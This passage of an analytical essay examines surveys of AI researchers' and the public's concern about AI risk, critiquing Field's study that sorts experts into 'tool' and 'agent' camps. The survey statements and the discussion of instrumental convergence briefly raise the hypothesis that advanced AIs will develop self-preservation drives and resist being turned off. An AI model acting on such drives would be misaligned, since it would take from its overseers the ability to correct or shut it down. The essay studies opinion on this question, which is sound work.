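Responses to the open question have been reported for only one survey, so they can't show whether extinction had become more prominent in researchers' minds. If 1% would have named existential risk in 2016, the share had tripled to 3%, though it was still too small for most polls to measure well. If 5% would have named it then, the share had fallen as researchers found more immediate things to worry about.

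### How often the public thinks about it

Surveys of the public have similar limits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, asked Americans how often they had thought about AI's long-term impacts on society. It reports that half had done so with some frequency and that a majority were concerned. Asking how often people think about an issue comes closer to measuring its salience than asking only whether it concerns them. But "long-term impacts" include jobs and education as well as extinction, and one survey can't show a trend.

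The non-profit JUST Capital (2026) asked the American public, investors and corporate leaders the same questions in three waves between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. In every wave, all three groups ranked "safety and security" first among their concerns about AI's impact, well above American competitiveness.

That is good evidence of a stable order of priorities, but a concern that already ranks first could stay there even if fear had doubled between the waves. Other concerns grew over the period. For example, the share of investors who expected AI to have a negative effect on social division and inequality rose from 68% to 78%. The top-ranked category is also very broad, so someone worried about stolen passwords could choose it as readily as someone worried about extinction.

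A ranking of concerns about AI also doesn't measure how much people worry about AI compared with inflation or healthcare. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask an open question about the most important problem and repeat it over several years.

### An attempt to find the camps in the data

A researcher can look for beliefs that tend to occur together instead of choosing a cut-off in advance. Field tried this with 111 people who had worked, published a paper or taken graduate courses in machine learning. He concluded that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

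Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, but he also emailed around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

To write the questions, he took transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers and used the language model Claude to extract their main objections to arguments about AI risk. He turned these into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Then he looked for pairs of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. The five statements at the centre of his two viewpoints are below, with each group's average rating:

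| Statement | Agree, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
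| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and the same was true of the last two statements. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to want general AI sooner and to know less about AI safety research.

This shows that certain beliefs go together, but not that experts fall into two groups. Height and weight are also correlated, yet people don't divide into two types, and most are somewhere in the middle. Experts could similarly be spread along a line from "tool" to "agent", with most near the centre.

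The published figures fit a spread of opinion better than a sharp division. If half of the respondents strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, the standard deviation of the ratings would be 2. If answers were spread evenly over all five options, it would be about 1.4. For Field's nine statements, it was between 1.03 and 1.32. That rules out respondents being split between the extremes, though they could still have formed two milder groups that mostly answered 2 and 4.

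Many people also held beliefs from both clusters. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a real danger.

The safety researchers have a large effect on the results, although apparently only seven of them answered, since every average in their column is a whole number divided by seven. They averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry averaged more than 3. They were similarly far from the others on whether people can always turn AI off. Even if the two statements were unrelated among everyone else, these seven people would create a correlation of about 0.13, roughly half the 0.25 that Field required to count two beliefs as connected.

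Field built all nine statements from objections to arguments about AI risk, so the answers were likely to divide people by whether they accepted those arguments. A questionnaire about misinformation, inequality and the power of large companies might have grouped the same people differently.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He suggests that communication about safety should start with better explanations of these ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the safety researchers learned the terms through their work. The paper's figures for familiarity are also inconsistent. Its abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, while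 one table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that take over AI research. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this would lead to explosive growth. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so the concern was probably common in both groups. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate how large either group is in the field as a whole.
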